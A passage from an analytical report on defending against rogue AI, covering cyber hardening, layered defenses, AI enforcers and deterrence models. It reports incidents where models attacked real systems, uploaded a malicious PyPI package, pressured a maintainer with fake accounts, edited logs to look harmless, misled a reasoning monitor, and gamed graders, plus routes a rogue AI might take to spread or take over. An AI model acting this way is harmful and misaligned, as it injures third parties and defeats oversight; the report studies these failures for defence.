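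A test in Britain was less reassuring. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weak path for the AI to find, but this one had none. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

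The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also turned off the model's safeguards against misuse, but that hardly matters here, since they wouldn't hold back a rogue AI.

The two British findings are compatible because good practice stopped the cheap AI tools that criminals had in the fall of 2026 but not the strongest models of that season. Zero Energy followed many of the usual recommendations, but it wasn't a network of formally verified programs, so the result doesn't refute Buterin's claim about the end state. It suggests that today's best practice will become inadequate fairly soon, as cheaper models catch up. The NCSC responded the same day by urging organizations to expose less to the internet and to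 patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### Power and water

Patching within hours is unrealistic for much of the equipment that runs power stations and waterworks. It may be decades old, its maker may have gone out of business, and the operator can't turn off the water supply to install an update. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years, and says years of buying "tech on the cheap" have left organizations exposed. Utilities therefore rely more on measures that work even if the software has flaws.

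One way to protect physical infrastructure is to separate the network that controls machinery from the one staff use for email. Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026), a security company's briefing, recommends this and says only a few designated computers should be able to log in to the machinery. Some plants go further and install a one-way link, which can send readings out but physically can't carry commands in. Separation helps less if the plant can't operate without its office computers. In 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast. The company itself shut down the pipeline, and drivers queued for gasoline for days.

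If separation fails, utilities can fall back on manual operation. A program can't turn a switch that only moves by hand, although it might deceive or pay a person to do it. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. This worked partly because the old grid still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them. A utility that automates everything to save money may lose both the switches and the skilled staff.

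Stockpiling spare parts, like building vaccine factories in advance, reduces what an attacker gains by shortening the disruption. Large power transformers, for example, weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build many of them to order. Delivery can take two years or more, so a region that loses several at once could face long blackouts unless it has spares.

### Class breaks

A burglar has to pick mechanical locks one at a time, but someone who finds a flaw in an electronic lock's software may be able to open every lock of that model. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this a class break, the discovery of one flaw that defeats every copy of a defense at once. Air filters don't have this problem, because a torn filter in one school doesn't affect those in other schools.

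Cryptography is especially exposed because banks, browsers and governments all rely on the same few mathematical schemes. They share these schemes because one that thousands of experts have tried to break is usually safer than one that a company invents for itself. But if the experts have all missed a flaw in a scheme, everyone who relies on it is vulnerable.

This nearly happened with HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check where a message or software update came from. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that effectively halved its key strength. The Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. Cryptographers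 measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 quintillion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

An AI on the defenders' side found the flaw in HAWK before anyone had deployed it, so no systems had to replace it. In that sense the episode went the way Buterin hopes. If a rogue AI had found the flaw first and waited a few years, it could have broken every system that used the new standard.

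The next scare was about schemes that organizations had already begun to install. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which protect secret keys and signatures, rely on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK also used lattices. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had produced, with machine-checked proofs. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than any previously known method. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the algorithm doesn't break either standard. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to continue adopting the new standards.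 On December 3 NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in them.

Weaknesses in cryptography that people use now also came to light that week. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported them to the US government. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. US officials urged a faster switch to newer cryptography but saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

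Keeping a cryptographic flaw secret gives defenders time to fix it, but not necessarily much. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. An AI that can find a flaw once can presumably find it again, and so can its competitors a few months later. Replacing a cryptographic scheme usually takes years, because it means changing phones, bank cards, satellites and much else.

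### Layers that fail together

Defenders who can't make one barrier perfect usually put several in a row. Suppose a water company has three layers of protection, and an attacker breaches each one 10 percent of the time. If the layers are independent, all three fail with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Now add a 5 percent chance that one shared flaw opens all three, perhaps because they run on the same operating system or accept the same administrator's password. The probability of total failure becomes

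0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1 percent, which is roughly 50 times as high. This is a common failure, in which several protections fail together because they share a cause. A fourth layer with the same weakness barely helps, since the total stays at about 5.0 percent. Reducing the chance of a shared flaw from 5 percent to 1 percent brings the total down to about 1.1 percent. So once a company has a few decent layers, it should spend its money on making them different from one another.

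A layer may also be missing without anyone knowing. Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, including protections that were silently switched off, according to *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026). If one of the company's three layers is off, the figure for independent layers rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

The 0.1 percent is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An AI that makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacks the NCSC has seen are easy to detect, which matters because a defender who notices the tenth attempt can prevent the other 990.

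AI defenses could introduce shared flaws of their own. If one model writes a company's software, reviews it and monitors the network, a blind spot in that model weakens all three tasks. Using models from different developers would help, though perhaps less than it seems, since developers train their models on much of the same material. CSIS also describes attacks that target defensive AI and can turn it against its owner.

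Layers of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness. A flaw in an operating system can't open a valve that only turns by hand, and a spare transformer in a warehouse is useful no matter which program failed. The same principle applies in cryptography. In 2025 NIST chose a backup for ML-KEM that relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, and many browsers already combine ML-KEM with an older scheme based on different mathematics, so an attacker has to break both.

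## How AI enforcers would detect, stop and punish violators

An AI enforcer has to notice a violation, work out which AI is responsible, decide what to do, stop the violator and, if the plan includes punishment, impose a penalty. Enforcement fails if any of these steps fails, whereas a well-hardened system fails only if an attacker gets past every layer. If each of the five steps works 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence works about 33 percent of the time. An enforcer that only needs to stop an attack can often skip identifying the violator and imposing a penalty, which raises the success rate to about 51 percent.

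### Noticing a violation

AI has already made some detective work much faster. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organizations. In August it found a fourth, in a batch of records that the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in a few weeks, faster than any human team could have read them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

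But the fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic also had detailed records of what its models had done, including their written reasoning. An enforcer would have no such records for a rogue AI running on stolen servers.

A rogue AI might also cover its tracks. In a July incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attacked a real software project during a security test. When someone challenged the model, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity, according to Scientific American. The institute caught the model because general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic.

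Traffic is probably better evidence than an AI's account of its actions. Anthropic tested whether its monitors, many of them AIs, would have caught the incidents it had found. The monitors that watch a model live and block its actions reliably caught this kind of behavior. A newer set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst case because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the target was part of a simulation. As far as Anthropic could tell, Mythos 5 was not trying to deceive anyone. A rogue AI that knew an enforcer was reading its reasoning could write it to mislead the enforcer.

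Outside the companies, enforcers would have less information for detecting violators. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that governments and developers have no common framework for recognizing that people are losing control of an AI. They add that anyone can modify and run an open-source model with little oversight.

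### Working out who did it

RAND, an American research organization, ran a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, starting in the spring of 2025. In two-hour sessions, a total of 50 participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. The scenario opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread through computers around the world and begun to take over factories.

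*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the players' advice in the first half of the game depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States can hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, and a rogue AI could exploit this by planting evidence implicating China.

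The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was guilty, and much of what they suggested was hardening. They proposed strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread this far, so they asked for a lot to be ready beforehand. They wanted experts who could quickly capture and study a copy of the AI, find out whose it was and tell whether the attack was an accident. This would probably require help from AI companies, where most of the talent is. They also wanted to be able to switch off particular machines instead of all of them. Some suggested building in physical switches, since a command sent over the network might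 not work on a compromised machine. Other requests were for communications that the AI couldn't tap, a private channel to Beijing, some means of counterattack, and backups for finance, food and health care. The players disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy suspect machines, because people might wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want than of what would work. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and in one session nine of the 12 were junior analysts. The scenario also settles attribution after a week, but a real investigation could take much longer or get the wrong answer.

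### Deciding who may act

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. That risk is a reason to let enforcers act automatically, but they would sometimes act on false alarms. Suppose an enforcer checks a million AI systems a day and wrongly accuses one in 100,000. It then makes ten false accusations a day, or about 300 for each real violation if there is one a month. Pausing ten innocent systems for an hour may be acceptable, but deleting them isn't. It therefore makes sense to automate mild, reversible responses and leave drastic ones to people, even though people are slower.

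Someone also needs the legal right to act. An AI enforcer could take one of five legal forms, which resemble the bodies that already protect people from human attackers.

| Legal form | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems | Has few rights on anyone else's machines |
| Police | Act against lawbreakers, with wider powers than a company | Must wait for a crime and stay within the country |
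| Army | Act abroad under the law of war | Usually can't act against its own citizens or, presumably, their AIs, and may provoke a war |
| Security service | Operate in secret at home or abroad, sometimes outside local law | May cause an international crisis if someone discovers it |
| Sovereign | Run the functions of a state, or closely advise its leader, and do whatever the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate, which people might not give an AI |

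A lot depends on whether the violator's owner cooperates. A company that has lost control of its AI will probably be glad to have an enforcer delete it. But an owner may believe that the AI is harmless, or may even want it to take over. In that case perhaps only the police could step in, and only after the AI had broken a law.

A lawful enforcer is at a disadvantage against an attacker that breaks the law. A rogue AI can copy itself to any server it manages to hack, and it can steal money and use it to hire people. The enforcer may need a warrant or the owner's permission to search one of those servers. If the server is abroad, it may need help from a government that doesn't want to give it. But the enforcer can openly use money, staff and data centers, and it can ask the authorities and the public for help. These are considerable advantages in a conflict that lasts months, but they may not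 matter much in one that lasts only days.

An enforcer that has to wait for a crime also can't act against a takeover that doesn't involve one. For example, an AI could earn money legally, buy companies, and give politicians such good advice that they stop making decisions without it. It would probably have to break some law eventually, if only to stop people from taking their power back, but by then it might control the police. A government could let enforcers act earlier against any AI that becomes too influential, but that would bring back Buterin's worry about Big Brother.

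### Stopping an AI that has spread

A violator is fairly easy to stop when it runs in one known place, because its operator can cut the power or the network connection. Neither was necessary in the British incident, because the human who maintained the software project rejected the malicious code.

Stopping a rogue AI is much harder if copies are running all over the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND's Michael Vermeer (2025) considers three extreme responses that the United States might attempt on its own at short notice: nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown and specialized AI tools.

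The explosions would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong enough pulses would take roughly 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack on themselves. The pulses might wreck the power grid but spare many computers, since buildings provide some shielding. The most practical target for shutting down the internet is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that operate its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate the rest of the search for it without the internet.

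Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, though he calls them highly speculative. Tools he calls "digital vermin", for example, would copy themselves from machine to machine and run useless calculations, leaving less computing power for the rogue AI. They would need to be good at hacking and to keep rewriting themselves so that the rogue AI couldn't wipe them out. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards, though the rogue AI might find it first.

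The other kind, "hunter/killer" AI, would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have to be capable enough to beat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that it can't be both, because the restrictions that keep it under control might make it too weak to win. But it could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from hacked devices. He thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions, assuming that more computing power makes an AI more capable.

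This advantage exists only if the rogue AI is a fugitive. If it is a leading company's newest model, running in the company's own data centers, and nobody knows it is rogue, it has the better hardware.

The hunter also has to be extremely thorough. Suppose it has a 99 percent chance of deleting each of 1,000 copies of the rogue AI. On average ten survive, and if their number doubles every day, there are 1,000 again within a week. The hunter would have to keep deleting copies indefinitely, or somebody would have to fix the flaws that let them in.

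### What could count as a penalty

Vermeer leaves out ways of deterring, coercing or persuading a rogue AI, although he expects them to be a critical part of any strategy. Ordinary human punishments don't work well on AIs. Prison takes away years of a person's life, but an AI can be paused for a decade without noticing.

If 1,000 copies of an AI are working toward the same goal, shutting down the one that broke the rules, which is the most obvious punishment, removes only a thousandth of the workers. Deleting all of them would be a serious loss to that goal, but it would also punish 999 copies that may have done nothing wrong, and copies that expect deletion whatever they do have no reason to behave. The threat would work better if a copy could save itself by reporting the others, provided it cares about saving itself.

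Taking away computing power is a more promising penalty because an AI needs it for almost any goal. Even an AI indifferent to its own survival gets less done with half the chips. The penalty would work best on an AI that rents many chips openly. One that steals computing power can replace a lost server by hacking another.

Excluding a violator from trade wouldn't require force. Chip makers, power companies, banks and other AIs could refuse to deal with it. An AI that depends on selling services might barely survive this, but it would matter little to one that already has its own factories and power plants. Trading partners would also have to recognize the violator, which could return under another name, as Mythos 5 considered doing.

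All of these penalties depend on the AI caring about the future. An AI that wants only to finish today's task has no long-term plans that a penalty could disrupt.

### Whether the violator knows

A threat of punishment can deter an AI only if the AI knows it is committing a violation, cares about the penalty and expects the punisher to survive. The incidents of summer 2026 provide evidence about the first condition.

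In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and they did. In the worst case, Mythos 5 needed an email address to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. To get the address, it first looked for a way to pay for a phone number, trying out credentials for payment services and searching for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

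Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted such statements. In September it said this had been a mistake, because the model had disregarded or misread considerable evidence that the systems were real. Its researchers had rerun the model from points partway through the incident and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. So the model was able to interpret the evidence correctly, but tended not to when doing so would have interfered with its task.

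Two other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model first decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then realized its mistake and stopped. It may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

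The British incident is a more direct test. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

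Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed this attack with simulated responses, so nobody could get hurt. During long tasks, a model writes a summary of its work so far for its own use. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the code and edited its summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let it continue or asked it about the situation. With about four edits, its answers described the attack as harmful and out of bounds more often than not. But it continued the attack every time, even with 16 edits. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section instructing it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 of those runs.

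Mythos 5 was the worst of the models the researchers tested, but six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that real people would be harmed. Depending on the model, they had considered possible harm in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs where they attacked. The exception, Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognized simulations too often. However, UK AISI had reported in September that Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

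These results are discouraging for deterrence. If Mythos 5 really believed that its victims were fictional, it wouldn't have expected punishment for attacking them. If part of its reasoning registered that they were real, as its answers suggest, that knowledge had little influence on what it did, and a warning about penalties might have had just as little. This last point is a guess, because the researchers' edits changed who the target was and what was allowed, not what would happen to the model afterwards. An explicit prohibition worked much better than evidence of harm, which is somewhat encouraging. An enforcer could use this by telling an AI plainly, while it is acting, that it has broken a rule.

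Newer models may also need fewer instructions to avoid causing harm. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes the difference to changes in training, but is cautious about how well simulated results carry over to the real world.

None of these models was a rogue AI in the full sense. They were recklessly pursuing a task that people had given them, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals of their own in the four incidents. A rogue AI planning a takeover would know that people would object, and its long-term plans would give it something to lose. But it might not expect punishment, either because a successful takeover would leave nobody to punish it or because it expects to subvert the enforcers or win them over.

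Nuclear powers deal with a similar problem by hiding missiles in submarines, which can retaliate even after the country they defend has been destroyed. People could try something like this with chips that stop working unless a human renews their license every few weeks. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its computing power. But it could wait to attack until it had found a way around the license or made its own chips.

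## How each kind of protection declines as the attacker grows stronger

A protector can be slightly or hopelessly outmatched, and it can be behind in one respect and ahead in another. A hunter AI might be a worse hacker than the rogue AI it is chasing but have far more computing power. The key question is how much protection remains as the attacker grows stronger. Protection might decline gradually, giving people a chance to respond, or it might collapse suddenly, with people losing nearly all of it once the attacker passes some level of strength, perhaps while everything still seems fine.

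### Attempts, successes and survivors

The three things to measure are how often AIs attempt attacks, how often the attempts succeed, and how much survives a successful attack. Suppose AIs have 100 opportunities to attack a country's power grid in a decade, and fear of punishment or failure deters them 90 times. Three of the ten attempts succeed, and each success destroys a tenth of the grid. A bigger penalty can only reduce the number of attempts. Better security reduces the share that succeed and may also discourage some attempts. Spare transformers reduce the damage from each success.

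The three measures don't always move together. A rogue AI that grows stronger may attempt fewer attacks, because it can wait for one that is almost sure to work. A decade without attacks could therefore mean that deterrence is working, or that a rogue AI is waiting for a better chance. Averages can also mislead. A 1 percent chance of losing everyone and a 20 percent chance of losing one person in 20 have the same expected death toll, but only the second is sure to leave people who can rebuild.

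### How steep the decline is

In the contest formula from Nakao's model, dᵏ / (dᵏ + aᵏ), the exponent k determines how abruptly protection declines as the attacker grows stronger. If k is 1, an attacker must become 81 times as strong to reduce a defense from holding nine times in ten to holding one time in ten. If k is 3, it must become about 4.3 times as strong, and if k is 10, about 1.6 times.

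The time this takes depends on how fast the attacker gains on the defender. If the attacker's relative strength doubles every six months, the fall from 90 to 10 percent takes a little over three years when k is 1, about 13 months when k is 3, and less than four months when k is 10. A defender could install a lot of equipment in three years but would barely have time to order it in four months.

### The cliff in punishment

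Deterrence by punishment can collapse suddenly even if the enforcer weakens slowly. Suppose an AI expects to gain 10 from a violation, after allowing for the chance that it fails, and the penalty is 50. If the chance of punishment is 21%, the expected penalty is 10.5 and the AI complies. If the chance is 19%, the expected penalty is 9.5 and the AI commits the violation. Deterrence therefore fails once the chance of punishment drops below 20%, and if a thousand copies of the AI have the same values and beliefs, it fails for all of them at once. An enforcer whose chance of punishing a violation had slipped from 60% to 25% would see no increase in violations, and might not realize that deterrence was close to failing.

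If the attackers differ in how much they expect to gain, the drop is smoother. Suppose their expected gains are spread evenly between 5 and 15. None of them attacks while q is above 0.3. At 0.25 a quarter of them attack, at 0.2 half, at 0.15 three-quarters, and below 0.1 all of them. The drop is still steep, but those with the most to gain attack first, which gives the enforcer some warning.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports an experiment that shows both patterns. In it, 12 AI models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, and the cheapest of these charged $2,400 more than the cheapest supplier overall. When the instructions only stated the requirement, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed it. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, obeying cost more than the expected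 fine, and the model's compliance fell to 34 percent. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it returned to 100 percent. Five other models always obeyed with or without the $2,400 fine, and average compliance across all 12 fell only from about 98 to 84 percent.

So for Gemini, a weak threat was worse than no threat. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study in which more parents came late after daycare centers introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. An enforcer that is losing control might do better to state its rules plainly than to advertise small penalties.

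Variety didn't help against every kind of pressure, though. In a version with a neutrally worded rule and the small fine, a user's urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9 percent or less, even though the models came from 11 developers. The experiment is also quite different from an attack by a rogue AI, since the company would have paid the fines and the models were trying to please their user.

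Being watched also seems to affect models unevenly. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every change had no reliable effect on cheating overall, although one model's rate fell from 95 to 43 percent. Two Claude models never cheated, whether or not they were told about an auditor.

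Even near-identical AIs can hold different beliefs. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation found one another on an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the attackers were trying to find out whether the grader would accept answers they had obtained illegitimately. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) models each agent as attacking only if its confidence that the grader checks how it got its answers passes an exact threshold. The more danger the agent sees in attacking, the higher that threshold is.

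A minority of the agents attacked for about thirty hours before most of the others joined within a day. If the agents had all held the same belief, the threshold would have made them start attacking together. Graber can reproduce the actual pattern by assuming that the agents' beliefs were widely spread and that discoveries posted on the board made attacking worthwhile for more and more of them. The spread of beliefs is inferred from who attacked when, not measured. If the inference is right, variety among the agents provided a warning, but nobody used it because OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm a week after activity on the board had died down.

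Graber also compares hardening with deterrence through detection. Hardening prevents agents from altering the records that the grader checks, so they have no reason to attack, however strongly they suspect a check, as long as attacking carries some risk. This doesn't require knowing much about the agents. Deterrence requires knowing more, because the perceived danger has to be large enough for that particular population, and nobody can measure in advance how large that is. Agents who watch others attack for days without consequences will probably also lower their estimate of the danger.

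### When violations overwhelm the enforcer

So far q has been fixed, but it can fall as violations increase. Mark Kleiman, a scholar of crime policy, called this "enforcement swamping" in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Justice Department. An enforcer with limited capacity can punish a smaller share of offenders when there are more of them, so each offender's risk of punishment falls.

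Suppose an enforcer can punish 100 violations a month and faces 1,000 AIs. Each AI gains 10 by attacking and loses 50 if punished. If ten attack, the enforcer punishes all ten, and each loses more than it gained. If all 1,000 attack, the chance of punishment, q, is only 0.1, so each AI expects a penalty of 5, which is less than its gain. Either situation can last indefinitely, and the tipping point is at 500 attackers, where q is 0.2. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kleiman gives the example of a school class, where the same children with the same teacher may end up well or badly behaved because of accidents early in the year.

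Kleiman concludes from this that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect, and that more capacity can mean less punishment in total. He had worked out both results formally with Beau Kilmer. In the example, if the enforcer could temporarily punish slightly more than 200 violations a month, attacking would no longer be worthwhile even if all 1,000 AIs were doing it. Once the AIs stopped attacking, the original capacity would be enough, and the enforcer would have hardly anyone to punish. A teacher can recover from a bad month this way, but people may not get the chance to recover if a thousand AIs attack at once.

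Guards and anyone else who has to respond to alarms get busier when more burglars try to break in, a problem that locks don't have.

### Dividing a budget between denial and punishment

Nakao's result that the weak should punish comes from a fairly short calculation. A defender has a budget Q and spends D of it on denial and P on punishment. The attacker sees the split and then decides whether to attack. Nakao sets the attacker's strength at 2 and k at 3, so the defender would repel an attack with probability

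w = D³ / (D³ + 8)

where 8 is 2³. The idea behind the exponent goes back to Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who analyzed air combat during the First World War. The stronger force destroys more and loses less in each exchange, so its advantage grows as the fight continues.

The attacker gains 5 if it wins and loses 5 if it is defeated. Each unit of punishment costs it another 2 either way. On average, attacking is therefore worth

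5(1 − w) − 5w − 2P = 5 − 10w − 2P

The attacker compares this with what it gets from leaving things as they are. The defender doesn't know that payoff, but considers every value between −5 and 5 equally likely. The probability that the attacker prefers peace then works out as

w + 0.2P

So denial alone deters with probability Q³ / (Q³ + 8), and punishment alone with probability 0.2Q.

| Defender's budget (attacker's strength is 2) | Denial alone | Punishment alone |
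|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A small army adds little to deterrence because it will almost certainly lose, while even a small penalty makes attacking less attractive. An army and punishment are equally good at a budget of 1.51, about three-quarters of the attacker's strength. With a smaller budget, the defender should spend everything on punishment.

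This crossover is sensitive to how much each unit of punishment harms the attacker. If the harm is 1 instead of 2, the crossover drops to 0.94. If the harm is more than about 2.65, there is no crossover, and punishment is the better choice at every budget. Nobody knows what the equivalent number would be for an AI.

Punishment also declines gradually in this model, because the defender is uncertain about the attacker. If the defender knew that the AI valued peace at exactly 0, punishment alone would deter it completely with a budget above 2.5 and not at all below that. Denial alone would deter it with a budget above 2. A defender weaker than the attacker couldn't deter it by either method. If the AI valued peace at 3, though, a budget of just over 1 would be enough for punishment, and 1.26 for denial. An outmatched defender therefore benefits a great deal from dealing with AIs that are already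 fairly content.

### Changing the assumptions

The next three calculations keep Nakao's figures but change one assumption at a time. They are not in the main part of his paper, and they mostly favor denial.

The advice to weak defenders reverses if the exponent k is 1 instead of 3, so that a small defense is worth something in proportion to its size. Denial alone then deters with probability Q / (Q + 2), which is 0.20, 0.33 and 0.50 for the three budgets in the table. This is better than punishment alone at every budget below 3, which includes every case where the defender is weaker than the attacker. Spending everything on denial is best up to a budget of about 1.16. Above that, some punishment is worth adding because further denial brings diminishing gains.

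Next, suppose that punishment has to get past the attacker's own defenses. Nakao assumes that it always arrives, but the Cold War strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out that a country can retaliate only with what it has left after the attack. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* summarizes his view, "we cannot deter an attack, which we cannot survive". If the punisher has to win the same kind of contest as a defending army, the probability of deterrence becomes

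0.2Q × Q³ / (Q³ + 8)

For budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2, the values are about 0.002, 0.02 and 0.20. Denial does better at all three budgets, with values of 0.02, 0.11 and 0.50.

The last change concerns what happens when deterrence fails. Nakao's main model counts only whether war breaks out, so it ignores the advantage that Zilincik and Sweijs take from Snyder, that denial can still protect people once it does. To include it, count people as safe if the attacker either holds back or attacks and loses. With denial alone, the probability of that is

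w + (1 − w) × w

With punishment alone, it is still 0.2Q, because nothing stops the attack once it starts. At a budget of 2, denial now keeps people safe 75 percent of the time and punishment 40 percent. The crossover falls from 1.51 to about 0.97, or from three-quarters of the attacker's strength to about half. In an appendix, Nakao gets nearly the same crossover, 0.98, for a defender who also cares how the war turns out.

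Punishment is still the better choice for a very weak defender in this last version. With a budget of 0.5, punishment keeps people safe 10 percent of the time and denial 3 percent. Even if some AIs ignored penalties but could still be deterred by strong defenses, punishment would remain better until the chance of facing such an AI reached about 70 percent. The case for denial at this budget depends on the other two changes, a gentler exponent or a punishment that may never arrive.

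All of these figures hold the attacker's strength at 2. If the defender's budget stays at 2 and the attacker grows, the probabilities of deterrence change as follows:

| Attacker's strength | Denial, k = 3 | Denial, k = 1 | Punishment that always arrives | Punishment that must get through, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
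| 16 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.001 |

Punishment that always arrives doesn't decline as the attacker grows stronger, because its formula doesn't include the attacker's strength, so Nakao's weak defenders should rely on it. If punishment might not get through, it declines as steeply as denial with the same exponent, and it is less likely than denial to deter at every strength in the table.

### Which assumptions fit a rogue AI

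A rogue AI probably resembles the attacker in the last column more than the one in the column before it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on national defense, argues that sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect on an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. An enforcer also has to find the AI and take away something it cares about, and both get harder as the AI improves. The exception would be a penalty the AI can't block, such as losing chips it can't make or steal.

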